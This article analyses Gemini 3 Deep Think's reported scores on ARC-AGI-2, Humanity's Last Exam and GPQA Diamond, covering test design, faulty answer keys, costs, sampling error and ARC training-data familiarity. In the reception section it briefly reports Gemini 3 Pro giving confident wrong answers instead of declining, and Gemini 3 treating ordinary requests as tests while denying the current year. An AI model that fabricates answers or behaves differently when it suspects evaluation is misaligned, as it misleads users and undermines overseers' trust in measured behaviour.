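# Gemini 3 Deep Think's launch scores on ARC-AGI-2, Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond

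## The three tests and what their scores mean

On 18 November 2025, Google announced Gemini 3, a new generation of its AI models, and a slower reasoning mode called Deep Think. Google reported that Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract grid puzzles; 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written academic questions; and 93.8% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test.

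The three percentages are not directly comparable. Random guessing scores 25% on GPQA Diamond and practically nothing on ARC-AGI-2. Some of the official answers to Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA Diamond are wrong, so even a perfect solver would score below 100% on those two tests.

### Deep Think and test-time compute

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A reasoning model writes many intermediate tokens before it gives its answer, and each one requires computation. Test-time compute, the computation a system uses while answering a question, not during training, varies widely. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) compared two settings of Gemini 3 on one puzzle from ARC-AGI-1, the older and easier version of the grid test. Gemini 3 Pro, the standard model, solved it with 96 reasoning tokens, while Deep Think used 138,000.

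A system can use its tokens on one long line of thought or on several at once. In parallel reasoning, it makes several attempts at the same question, then compares, selects or combines them. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports how much this can help. On a 15-problem American high-school mathematics contest, OpenAI's o1 model averaged 74% with one attempt per problem. The same model scored 83% with the consensus of 64 attempts, and 93% with the best of 1,000 as picked by a learned scoring function.

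Longer reasoning does not always improve accuracy, though. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, by the makers of Humanity's Last Exam (Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium, 2026), compares the accuracy of several reasoning models across answer lengths. Accuracy rose steadily up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. Part of the fall may occur because models write their longest answers to the questions that are hardest for them.

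Doshi (2025) explained how Deep Think works in one sentence of Google's 4 December 2025 release post, *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*. Doshi wrote that it "uses advanced parallel reasoning to explore multiple hypotheses simultaneously" and builds on variants of an earlier Deep Think for Gemini 2.5. Doshi did not say how many hypotheses it explores, how it chooses among them or how much computation it uses, so readers of the post cannot tell how much of Deep Think's lead over the standard model comes from better reasoning and how much from making more attempts.

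### ARC-AGI-2

François Chollet introduced the ARC puzzles in 2019 to measure how well a system learns a new rule from a few examples, while keeping the effect of prior knowledge as small as possible. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit, released the second version in March 2025. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Each task starts with demonstration pairs, typically two to five. Each pair shows an input grid and the output grid that an unstated rule produces from it. The solver must then produce the outputs for one or more new test inputs, with two attempts at each. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, and each cell holds one of ten values. People see these values as colours, while the foundation's test software gives models arrays of integers.

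One published puzzle, simplified here, requires counting holes. The first demonstration has a small key in one corner, showing a blue rectangle with one hole and a red rectangle with two. Elsewhere in the grid are irregular shapes, all in the same neutral colour. In the output, the shapes with one hole have turned blue and those with two have turned red. The second demonstration has a different key, in which two holes go with green, so a solver who learned "two holes means red" has to realise that the key must be read afresh in every grid. The test input has its own key too. The puzzle requires no schooling beyond counting, yet Chollet and colleagues found that leading AI systems had great trouble with symbols whose meaning is defined within the puzzle. Other tasks combine several rules, or chain steps so that each depends on the result of the one before.

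The foundation publishes some of the tasks for training and practice evaluation, and holds back two sets of 120, one semi-private and one private. It scores commercial models on the semi-private set. Because those models run on their providers' servers, the foundation has to send the tasks there, and Chollet and colleagues acknowledge some risk of leakage. The foundation keeps the private set from commercial services and uses it for contest entries that run offline. Average human accuracy on the evaluation sets differs by no more than one percentage point, because the foundation matched them for difficulty, so a score on one should predict a score on another unless tasks have leaked.

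Two human scores circulate for this test, 100% and about 60%. Both come from sessions the foundation held between November 2024 and May 2025, in which 407 people worked through candidate puzzles in a conference room. They made 13,405 attempts at individual test inputs and solved 8,277, or 62%. Many of those puzzles never entered the final test. A puzzle advanced only if at least two people solved one or more of its test inputs within their first two tries. Among the puzzles that survived selection and validation, people solved 66% of the test inputs they attempted, or 75% when Chollet and colleagues aggregated the results by task.

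The 100% means that at least two testers solved each task in the final sets, out of the two to ten who tried it. This is a result of how the foundation chose the puzzles. It shows that ordinary people can do them, but not that any one person would get them all right. The 60-odd per cent is a more natural comparison for a model's score, and Deep Think's 45.1% is below that too. The testers' professions, programming experience and mathematical background were not clearly related to how well they did, which supports the claim that the puzzles do not reward specialised knowledge.

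Chollet and colleagues report paying testers $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each task solved. Testers attempted about 26 test inputs per session, so each attempt cost very roughly $7 to $9, or $14 to $18 for two people to try the same input. These figures are only a rough benchmark for a machine's cost per task, because they are prices for recruiting volunteers to a study and most of the money paid for attendance. The timings are also rough. The ARC-AGI-2 paper reports that people took 2.7 minutes on average to finish a task, while the foundation's paper on the next test in the series, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives about 5 minutes.

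Faulty answers are a minor problem in ARC-AGI-2. The ARC Prize Foundation found wrong cells in a handful of demonstration pairs, saw no effect on whether people could solve the tasks, and corrected them. Scores are meaningful up to 100%, but Chollet and colleagues treat anything under 5% as noise.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE, tests knowledge as well as reasoning. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, collected its 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly professors, researchers and people with graduate degrees, at more than 500 institutions. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and the other subjects range from chemistry to classics. One sample question asks for a translation of a Palmyrene tombstone inscription, and another asks how many tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird's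 tail supports. About a quarter of the questions are multiple-choice, with five or more options, and the rest require an exact short answer.

The organisers wanted questions that existing AI could not answer, so contributors had to test each question on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before submitting it. They also had to test questions without images on two other OpenAI models. An exact-answer question passed only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed, and two rounds of human review cut these down to the final set. Contributors received $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500.

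This filter explains why models scored so low when the test came out, since the organisers had discarded the questions those models could answer. It also easily lets through questions whose official answer is wrong, because models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. Human review was meant to catch such errors, but the Center for AI Safety and colleagues did not expect reviewers to verify each worked solution in full. Grading doesn't catch them either, because the grader, OpenAI's o3-mini, compares the final answer with the official one, allowing for equivalent formats and small numerical differences, and is instructed not to attempt the problem itself.

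FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the biology and chemistry questions for such errors. Using human review and AI analysis of the published literature, it concluded that about 29% had wrong or misleading answers, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The test's makers had students from leading American universities solve samples of 200 questions, then passed disagreements among students, question authors and organisers until they agreed. Their estimate was lower: experts dispute 15.4% of the public set. For a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions, they estimated 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to flag a question.

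The Center for AI Safety and colleagues take that jump as evidence that lone reviewers overcount. They say that some questions rest on a contributor's own laboratory experience, which no literature search will confirm, and that in several cases one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper the others had missed. This defends individual answers fairly well, but it is a weaker defence of the test, because an outsider cannot check an answer that rests on unpublished experience.

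The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, February 2026), came from a team at Alibaba and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several AI models made eight attempts at each question as a cross-check, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain. One error was in a question about speculative decoding, a technique in which a draft model proposes tokens and a target model accepts each one with probability min(1, P_target/P_draft), where P_target and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to that token. The question asked for the acceptance rate when the draft and target models are the same. The two probabilities are then equal, so the rate is exactly 1, but the official answer was "less than 1" because the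 question's author had factored in small numerical differences between hardware routines, which are irrelevant to a question about theory.

Many of the 1,143 revisions changed only the worked solution, which isn't used in scoring, so the total is not a count of wrong answers. The score changes give a better estimate of how many questions had their wording or answer changed. On all the text-only questions, Gemini 3 Pro went from 40.4% on the original test to 48.2% on the revised one, a gain of 7.8 points. On just the questions with a changed wording or answer, it went from 19.0% to 48.9%, a gain of 29.9 points. If those questions account for the whole overall gain, they make up about 26% of the text-only set. The same calculation gives the same share for GPT-5.2, Grok 4.1 and two Claude models.

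There is some reason for caution about the 26% figure, since Alibaba develops competing models and AI systems helped with the checking, which could have shifted revisions towards answers that models already give. Still, the figure is close to what FutureHouse found in its narrower field.

A solver who was always right and never matched a faulty official answer would therefore score about 85% by the makers' estimate and about 74% by the one implied by Zhai and colleagues. The 689 unsettled questions could lower the second figure. Deep Think's 41.0% is far below both ceilings, so at this level the faults mostly pull scores down. They also distort comparisons between models. Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 7.1 points on the original questions and by 4.9 on the revised ones.

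### GPQA Diamond

GPQA stands for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A. Specialists wrote its 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry so that a web search would not reveal the answers. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) summarises the original human results. People with or working towards a doctorate in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting questions that they later recognised as flawed. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, despite having unrestricted web access and spending an average of more than half an hour on each question.

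Those scores are for the full set. The Diamond subset holds the 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. The original checkers can't serve as a baseline for it, because selecting the questions this way guarantees them a score of 100%. When OpenAI tested o1, it recruited new experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. In a December 2025 post, it put the expert baseline for GPQA at 70%. Requiring two experts to agree with the official answer also removed many bad questions at the outset, which HLE's filter against AI models could not do.

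For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 20 validators, 17 of them with a relevant PhD, check step-by-step solutions to all 198 GPQA Diamond questions. The researchers marked seven questions (3.5%) as unreliable because the validators disagreed with the question's author. For several of these, an original checker had also voiced doubts. The true number could be somewhat higher, because the validators worked from a version of the author's solution, and errors are easier to miss when reading an argument than when solving the problem from scratch.

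Later checks relied on the behaviour of models. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses a statistical method to find suspect questions from the pattern of right and wrong answers across models of different strength. It flagged 6 of the 165 GPQA Diamond questions it covered, but the study assumed that the official answers were correct and treated the flags as false alarms, where stronger models converge on a tempting wrong option. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports a manual check of three questions. Independent evidence indicated that the first had a wrong official answer, the second was ambiguous, and the third listed the same wrong option twice. Three questions are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show that faulty questions were still in use in October 2026.

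With seven faulty questions out of 198, the highest score a model can realistically get is about 96.5%, or slightly more if it happens to match a faulty answer. Deep Think's 93.8% corresponds to roughly 186 correct answers and 12 misses, and as many as seven of those misses could be due to the faulty questions. Each question is worth half a percentage point, so a two-point gap between models at this level is four questions, fewer than the seven in dispute.

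## The claims of 18 November 2025 and how they were measured

On the day of the announcement, Google released Gemini 3 Pro and held Deep Think back. Pichai, Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu, in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*, wrote that safety testers would get it first and subscribers to the AI Ultra plan some weeks later, so the public could not check its scores at launch. Google showed them in a chart beside those of five other models. Kellogg (2025), in *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, transcribed the figures:

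| Model | Humanity's Last Exam | GPQA Diamond | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | 41.0% | 93.8% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 37.5% | 91.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 21.6% | 86.4% | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 13.7% | 83.4% | 13.6% |
| GPT-5 Pro (OpenAI) | 30.7% | 88.4% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.1 (OpenAI) | 26.5% | 88.1% | 17.6% |

Deep Think came first on every test and Gemini 3 Pro second. Deep Think beat the best model from another company by 5.4 points on GPQA Diamond, 10.3 on HLE and 27.5 on ARC-AGI-2. ARC-AGI-2 also had the largest change between generations of Gemini, since Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4.9%, within the range that the test's makers treat as noise.

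### Who measured each score

Of Deep Think's three scores, only the one on ARC-AGI-2 was listed with an outside tester, the ARC Prize Foundation. For the other two, the best guide to Google's methods is Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), which covers results from February 2026 and so is only indirect evidence about November. According to it, Google itself ran HLE on Deep Think, took Gemini 3 Pro's HLE score from a leaderboard run by Scale AI, and generally took other companies' scores from those companies' reports. If Google did the same in November, the HLE column combines measurements by several parties, who may have used different prompts and settings.

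Google DeepMind's scores are "pass @1" unless marked otherwise, meaning that only one final answer per question counts. Deep Think can still explore many lines of thought before it submits that answer. Google DeepMind also averages several trials on smaller tests, and the GPQA Diamond score suggests that it did so in November. The test has 198 questions, and 185 correct answers make 93.4% while 186 make 93.9%, so a single complete run cannot produce the reported 93.8%.

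According to the chart's labels, all six models took HLE and GPQA Diamond without tools. Google DeepMind also lists an HLE score of 45.8% for the standard model, Gemini 3 Pro, with web search and code execution, which is higher than Deep Think's score without tools.

### Verification by ARC Prize

ARC Prize announced the label "ARC Prize Verified" on 4 November 2025, two weeks before Google used it. Companies had been publishing their own ARC scores, and ARC Prize objected that differences in puzzles and prompts made the scores impossible to compare. It would recognise only scores it had measured on hidden puzzles, and it recruited a panel of academics to audit the process. In the same post, it welcomed donations from five AI labs and said that donating does not affect verification.

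ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* sets out the procedure. For each model, the foundation writes a configuration that fixes the reasoning level and the token limit. It then sends the model the semi-private puzzles, and the model returns answer grids. The provider must agree not to retain the data. The foundation makes a single run, which may cost no more than $10,000. It calculates the cost from the provider's public price per token, regardless of what the provider spends on computation. The academic panel reviews the method but not every result.

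This version of the policy mentions GPT-6 Astra, a 2026 model, so the foundation has revised it since testing Deep Think, and some rules may be newer than the test. This uncertainty matters most for the rules on tools. Under the 2026 version, the foundation enables no tools by default, including code execution, and declares any exception in the model's configuration.

Pichai and colleagues said Deep Think scored 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2 "with code execution", and Google repeated the phrase when it released Deep Think in December. In the launch chart, Deep Think's ARC-AGI-2 bar is striped and the other five bars are plain. The legend for that panel distinguishes "tools on" from "tools off". Kellogg transcribed all the bars as tools-off, but probably misread the chart, given the stripes and Google's wording.

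The label and the note could both be accurate. The research group Epoch AI tested the previous version in the Gemini app for *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*, and the model had built-in access to code execution and web search there. If Gemini 3 Deep Think also ran code on Google's servers, the foundation could have tested a system that had a tool without supplying any itself. The foundation may instead have made an exception.

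Running code is an advantage on these puzzles. A model can write its guess at the rule as a short program, run it on the demonstration grids, compare the output with the correct grids cell by cell, and revise the program until they match. Without code, it has to work through each grid in text, where it can get a cell wrong even when it has the right rule. The 14-point gap between Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro therefore reflects both longer reasoning and code execution, and the two effects can't be separated using the published scores.

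### What the ARC scores cost

Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1% at $0.81 per task, according to ARC Prize's review of the year (2025). Deep Think's cost is less certain. TBPN Digest's *Google launches Gemini 3, doubling state-of-the-art on ARC-AGI v2 benchmark* (2025), a summary of a talk show, gives $77 per task. The summary has errors elsewhere (it names the previous leader as "GPT-4 Thinking"), but its cost figure is consistent with Zvi Mowshowitz's statement in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine* that Deep Think cost 100 times as much as Gemini 3 Pro, since $77 is 95 times $0.81.

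The figure was almost certainly an estimate. A footnote on ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says that some costs are provisional, calculated from Gemini 3 Pro's prices for a model "to be retested once released". The footnote doesn't name the model, but Deep Think fits the description. ARC Prize also warns there that results marked "preview" are unofficial and may rest on incomplete testing, and launch-day accounts gave Deep Think's entry that label. So ARC Prize measured the score itself, but before Google had finished releasing Deep Think or set a price for it.

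Deep Think's run of 120 puzzles cost about $9,240, at $77 each. The $10,000 cap is about $83 per puzzle, so Deep Think was close to the most expensive system the foundation would test. Gemini 3 Pro's whole run cost about $97.

The price of the improvement is the extra cost per puzzle divided by the extra share of puzzles solved:

($77 − $0.81) / (0.451 − 0.311) ≈ $544

Deep Think solved about 17 more puzzles than Gemini 3 Pro, at a cost of about $544 for each additional puzzle. Much of that money went on puzzles that Gemini 3 Pro also solved or that neither could solve.

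The same pattern appears on the easier ARC-AGI-1. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 75% at $0.49 per task and Deep Think scored 87.5% at "presumably" $44.26. The extra spending comes to about $350 for each additional puzzle solved. According to the same analysis, an early version of OpenAI's o3 needed more than $1,000 per task a year earlier to reach 88%, over twenty times Deep Think's cost.

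The expense comes from the number of tokens. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzle labelled 4cd1b7b2, Gemini 3 Pro used 96 reasoning tokens and Deep Think used 138,000. Gemini 3 Pro launched at $12 per million output tokens, or $18 for requests longer than 200,000 tokens. At the lower rate, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning on this puzzle cost about a tenth of a cent and Deep Think's about $1.66. Both models solved it, so the additional tokens did not improve the result. Chollet and colleagues observe that higher reasoning settings tend to use more tokens even when a puzzle does not require them, and that the extra tokens let a model explore and check more ideas.

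Even 138,000 tokens is small for Deep Think. If output tokens make up nearly all of the cost, Deep Think's $77 per ARC-AGI-2 puzzle corresponds to 4 to 6 million tokens, and Gemini 3 Pro's $0.81 to fewer than 70,000. The estimate uses one model's prices for both, so it mainly compares how much text they produced.

### How much of each gain could be chance

A test is a sample of the questions its makers might have asked, and another sample of equal difficulty would give a slightly different score. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for a score p on n questions it is √(p(1 − p)/n). For the difference between two independent scores, it is the square root of the sum of the squares of their standard errors. A range of about two standard errors on either side of the observed difference covers the true difference roughly 95% of the time.

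| Test | Deep Think's gain over Gemini 3 Pro | Questions | Standard error | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 14.0 points | 120 | 6.2 points | 1.8 to 26.2 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 3.5 points | 2,500 | 1.4 points | 0.8 to 6.2 |
| GPQA Diamond | 1.9 points | 198 | 2.6 points | −3.2 to 7.0 |

These ranges are probably too wide, because both models answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard. If Deep Think solved every ARC-AGI-2 puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved, plus 17 more, the standard error falls to about 3.2 points and the range narrows to roughly 8 to 20 points. The gain on ARC-AGI-2 is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. With only one run per model, nobody can tell how much a second run would have changed either score.

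The HLE gain is about 88 questions, also more than sampling error would readily produce. The greater concern is how the two scores were obtained. If Google tested Deep Think itself and took Gemini 3 Pro's score from Scale AI, different settings could account for part of the 3.5-point gap. The Alibaba team that audited HLE measured Gemini 3 Pro at 40.4% on the original text-only questions, almost three points above its launch score on the full exam and close to Deep Think's 41.0%. The audit used different questions, so it doesn't overturn the gain, but it shows how much the choice of questions can change an HLE score.

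The GPQA Diamond gain amounts to about four of the 198 questions and could easily be noise. In the most favourable case for Deep Think, it got everything right that Gemini 3 Pro did, and four more. Even then, if the two models were equally good and each of those four questions was equally likely to favour either one, all four would favour the same model one time in eight. Averaging over repeated runs makes each model's score on these questions more stable, but does not add questions to the set.

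### The systems missing from the chart

The chart's best ARC-AGI-2 score from another company was GPT-5.1's 17.6%. Two individuals, Jeremy Berman and Eric Pang, had already reached 29.4% and 26.0% in September 2025 with refinement systems, software that has a model propose, check and revise its answers. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists both results. The foundation ran both systems and verified their scores on the same semi-private set that it used for Deep Think.

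Both systems used xAI's Grok 4. *How I got the highest score on ARC-AGI again* describes Berman's procedure. Grok 4 first writes 30 candidate rules for a puzzle in plain English. Other copies of the model apply each rule to the demonstration grids, and the program scores the results against the known answers. If no rule is perfect, the model revises each of the best five after seeing where its output was wrong. If that fails too, it combines the strongest rules into five new ones, for a maximum of 40 attempts. Pang's system writes its rules as Python programs and saves them in a library so that it can reuse them on later puzzles.

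In *the top 2 ARC entries are by individuals*, Kellogg (2025) reproduced Pang's table of scores and costs, which includes Grok 4 on its own. The costs below for Berman and Pang are the leaderboard's totals divided by 120.

| System | ARC-AGI-2 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | 45.1% | about $77 (provisional) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.1% | $0.81 |
| Berman's system, with Grok 4 | 29.4% | $30.40 |
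| Pang's system, with Grok 4 | 26.0% | $3.97 |
| GPT-5.1 | 17.6% | $1.17 |
| Grok 4 | 16.0% | $2.17 |

Against Berman's system, Deep Think's lead shrinks from 27.5 points to 15.7, or about 19 puzzles. That is still too large to be due to chance, but Deep Think cost about two and a half times as much. Google could reasonably answer that its chart compared models, while Berman and Pang had built software around someone else's model. That distinction is weaker for Deep Think than for the other entries in the chart, because Deep Think also tries several hypotheses before answering and could run code on this test.

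Berman's method added 13.4 points to Grok 4's score at 14 times the cost, and Pang's added 10 points at less than twice the cost. Deep Think added 14 points to Gemini 3 Pro's score at about 95 times the cost. Deep Think started from a higher score, where the remaining puzzles were presumably harder, so the methods are not strictly comparable. Still, others had already used extra test-time compute to achieve gains of about this size before November 2025, and had done so much more cheaply.

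Gemini 3 Pro's result looks stronger beside these systems than it does in Google's chart. It beat Berman's system by only 1.7 points, or two puzzles, which could well be noise, but it cost less than a thirty-seventh as much and used no refinement software. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* infers from the two Gemini scores that Google had made "a major breakthrough" in training, and suggests that Google may have taught the model to do internally what systems like Berman's do with external software. The scores alone cannot confirm that explanation, but they show that a standard model could now match the best refinement system of two months earlier for under a dollar a puzzle.

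## Reception, release and the first doubts

Most early reactions to the launch were about Gemini 3 Pro, which the public could use from 18 November 2025. People outside Google and its testers knew Deep Think only by its scores.

### Praise, caution and complaints

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected dozens of responses in *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*. One of the most enthusiastic came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, which helped create HLE. Hendrycks had just published a leaderboard of AI models and called Gemini 3 "the largest leap in a long time". He didn't specify a version, but he presumably based the remark on Gemini 3 Pro, since Deep Think was not yet available.

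In The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever*, Alberto Romero dismissed most benchmark scores as noise but found the ARC-AGI-2 results surprising. Earlier models had clustered between 0% and 15%, and Romero wrote that Gemini 3 Pro scored twice as high as its rivals and Deep Think three times as high. Against GPT-5.1, the best rival in Google's chart, the ratios were 1.8 and 2.6. Romero's comparison, like Google's chart, left out Berman's refinement system. Despite the gains, Romero did not consider a score below 50% a victory on puzzles that people find easy.

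The Independent's *New Google AI posts top marks in ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’* (2025) called Gemini 3 the closest thing yet to superintelligence and described HLE as a test designed to identify it. The headline was based on Gemini 3 Pro's 37.5%, and Deep Think's 41.0% appeared further down. Even a perfect score would not show superintelligence. It would require more knowledge than any one person has, but nearly 1,000 specialists between them already had all the answers. On launch day John Coogan, a host of the technology talk show TBPN, doubted that anyone was claiming superintelligence.

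Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 a day early and liked it, but urged caution about public benchmarks. He worried that developers could train models on material that closely resembles test questions without copying them. They can find or write such material by representing texts as points in a mathematical space where similar texts lie close together. He did not accuse Google of doing this, but said every team was under pressure to because the others were doing it. He advised people to talk to the model and wait for results from private tests.

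Mowshowitz believed the scores were real, but noted Deep Think's high price and objected that Gemini 3 Pro tended to make things up. On a test of factual knowledge by the firm Artificial Analysis, Gemini 3 Pro answered 53% of questions correctly. When it did not have the right answer, it gave a wrong one 88% of the time instead of declining to answer, compared with 51% for GPT-5.1 and 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy scores on HLE and GPQA Diamond do not penalise this, because a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. Deep Think may have behaved differently from Gemini 3 Pro.

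Mowshowitz also cited the writer Alice Blair, who found that Gemini 3 often treated ordinary requests as tests or fiction and denied that the year was 2025. Blair speculated that Google had trained the model too heavily on evaluations and left the problem unfixed because it raised scores.

### Mike Knoop's puzzle

Mike Knoop, a co-founder of ARC Prize, discussed the results on TBPN on launch day. He had seen more of Deep Think than most commentators because the foundation had just tested it. Google sponsors TBPN, as Coogan told viewers.

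Knoop considered the main result to be that Gemini 3 had roughly doubled the best ARC-AGI-2 score. ARC-AGI-2 puzzles are more complex than those in ARC-AGI-1 and take people minutes instead of seconds, and Knoop saw the gain as real progress on that added complexity. The jump, which looked abrupt in Google's chart, was close to what Knoop had expected. At the start of 2025, Knoop had predicted that the best scores at the end of the year would be about 50% on the public leaderboard and 25% in the foundation's contest for offline systems. Deep Think scored 45.1%, and the contest winner scored 24%.

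The results on the easier ARC-AGI-1 surprised Knoop more. Knoop had assumed that a system able to solve half of ARC-AGI-2 would solve all of ARC-AGI-1, but Deep Think reached only 87.5%. On dozens of tasks, Gemini 3 made mistakes that people would avoid or quickly notice. For a given cost, it was only a little better on ARC-AGI-1 than the best earlier systems.

Grid size may be part of the explanation. In a post quoted by The Algorithmic Bridge, Knoop noted that the ARC-AGI-1 tasks Deep Think failed had relatively large grids. An answer counts only if every cell is right, so larger grids leave more room for error. If a solver knows the rule and fills in each cell correctly with probability 0.999, independently of the others, it completes a 10 by 10 grid correctly 0.999^100 ≈ 90% of the time, but a 30 by 30 grid only 0.999^900 ≈ 41% of the time. Romero connected Knoop's observation to an older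 criticism of ARC, that it measures how much information a model can keep track of more than how well it reasons. Running code should prevent many of these errors, so if Deep Think could run code on ARC-AGI-1 too, grid size is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Knoop hypothesized that reasoning systems adapt well only where the underlying model was trained on plenty of similar data and the system can check its answers. Their ability is therefore uneven, even on tasks that look alike to people. Knoop also suspected that these systems do not search widely enough. Knoop estimated that they had become 100 to 300 times more efficient in a year, yet they did not seem to use the added efficiency to try more candidate solutions.

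Coogan raised the possibility that Google had gamed the test, but gave two reasons to doubt it: Google had behaved well in the past, and a company that could game ARC-AGI-2 would have gamed ARC-AGI-1 too. Knoop briefly agreed and added that the foundation had also verified Gemini 2.5 earlier that year. The second reason is a fair argument against leaked answers, which would probably have produced a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-1. It is weaker against heavy practice on similar puzzles, which could raise both scores without making either perfect.

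### The colour names

On 5 December, ARC Prize published evidence that Gemini 3 was familiar with ARC puzzles. Models receive the puzzles only as integers, and the foundation's prompt mentions neither ARC nor colours. Yet Deep Think's reasoning matched the integers to ARC's colours: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid."

When ARC displays puzzles to people, it shows 3 as green and 6 as magenta. This pairing is a convention that can't be inferred from the integers. Standard colour codes for text terminals, for example, use yellow for 3 and cyan for 6. The model had therefore almost certainly learned ARC's pairing in training. ARC Prize concluded that the underlying model had seen a good deal of ARC data, enough to recognise the format from the arrays alone.

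Deep Think could have learned to recognise the format without seeing the 120 hidden puzzles. Papers, code and online discussions about the published puzzles have used the same colours for years.

ARC Prize nevertheless thought that this familiarity was helping models. In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones, so hidden test questions reveal the problem. In January 2026, Chollet and colleagues described a different kind, which arises because a reasoning model can adapt what it knows to problems somewhat different from any it has seen. If the public and hidden puzzles are too similar, for example because both were drawn at random from the same distribution, many hidden puzzles will resemble something in the training data of a model trained on enough public material. The model can then do well on the hidden set and still struggle with an equally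 simple puzzle of another kind.

In the hole-counting puzzle, a small key in the corner shows which colour goes with which number of holes. Someone who has never seen an ARC puzzle must first realise that this figure is a key. A model that has practised on thousands of puzzles with keys, and thousands more about recolouring shapes, only has to combine two familiar ideas. Both may produce the correct grid, but the model's answer is weaker evidence that it can learn something new.

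The foundation's 2025 contest offers some evidence that practice carries over to hidden puzzles. The winning team, NVARC, scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. It relied heavily on synthetic training data and trained its model further on each test puzzle's demonstrations. Because NVARC combined several techniques, the result does not show how much the synthetic data contributed.

Filtering the training data would not solve this problem. Test makers often put a canary string, a unique marker, in their files so that developers can find and exclude them. According to *Gemini 3 Pro is a vast intelligence with no spine*, Dave Orr of Google confirmed that Google searches for the contents of tests rather than for the marker. Mowshowitz thought it should do both. But the public ARC training puzzles are legitimate practice material, and newly generated puzzles in the same style need not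 contain the marker or any copied text.

ARC Prize could not say how much the overfitting had raised scores, or whether it was intentional. To measure the effect, someone would have to test Gemini 3 on equally hard puzzles in an unfamiliar format, or compare it with a version trained without ARC material, which only Google could make. A model could learn the colour names from general web pages or from puzzles that a developer had deliberately gathered for training, so the names don't show whether the overfitting was intentional.

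The overfitting argument matters most when comparing generations. If Google trained Gemini 3 on more ARC-like material than Gemini 2.5, that could explain part of the rise from 4.9% to 31.1%. It is less likely to explain Deep Think's 14-point lead over Gemini 3 Pro, since the two presumably share most of their training. Rival models may also have benefited, because ARC Prize's argument covers reasoning systems in general, although its published example came from Gemini. ARC Prize also regarded the ability to adapt to nearby problems as real progress.

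It does undercut Romero's claim that ARC-AGI was "Goodhart-proof", meaning that it remained a good measure even as companies competed to do well on it. Romero argued this because companies still could not beat the test, but a test can be hard to beat and still reward practice.

### The release of 4 December

Google released Deep Think on 4 December 2025 to subscribers to its AI Ultra plan, which cost $250 a month. They could select it in the Gemini app, and answers usually took a few minutes. With the release, Google repeated the three scores from November.

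In the announcement, Doshi also wrote that Deep Think built on variants of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC). Pichai and colleagues had mentioned neither contest in the launch post.

The IMO is a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each, and about 8% of contestants win gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reported that Google's system solved five problems perfectly and scored 35 of 42 points. It worked in ordinary language within the contest's 4.5-hour time limit, and the official coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students'. Google had prepared it for the contest with extra training on multi-step reasoning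 and theorem proving, access to a collection of high-quality solutions, and general hints on how to approach IMO problems. The organisers confirmed that the answers were correct but did not examine the system.

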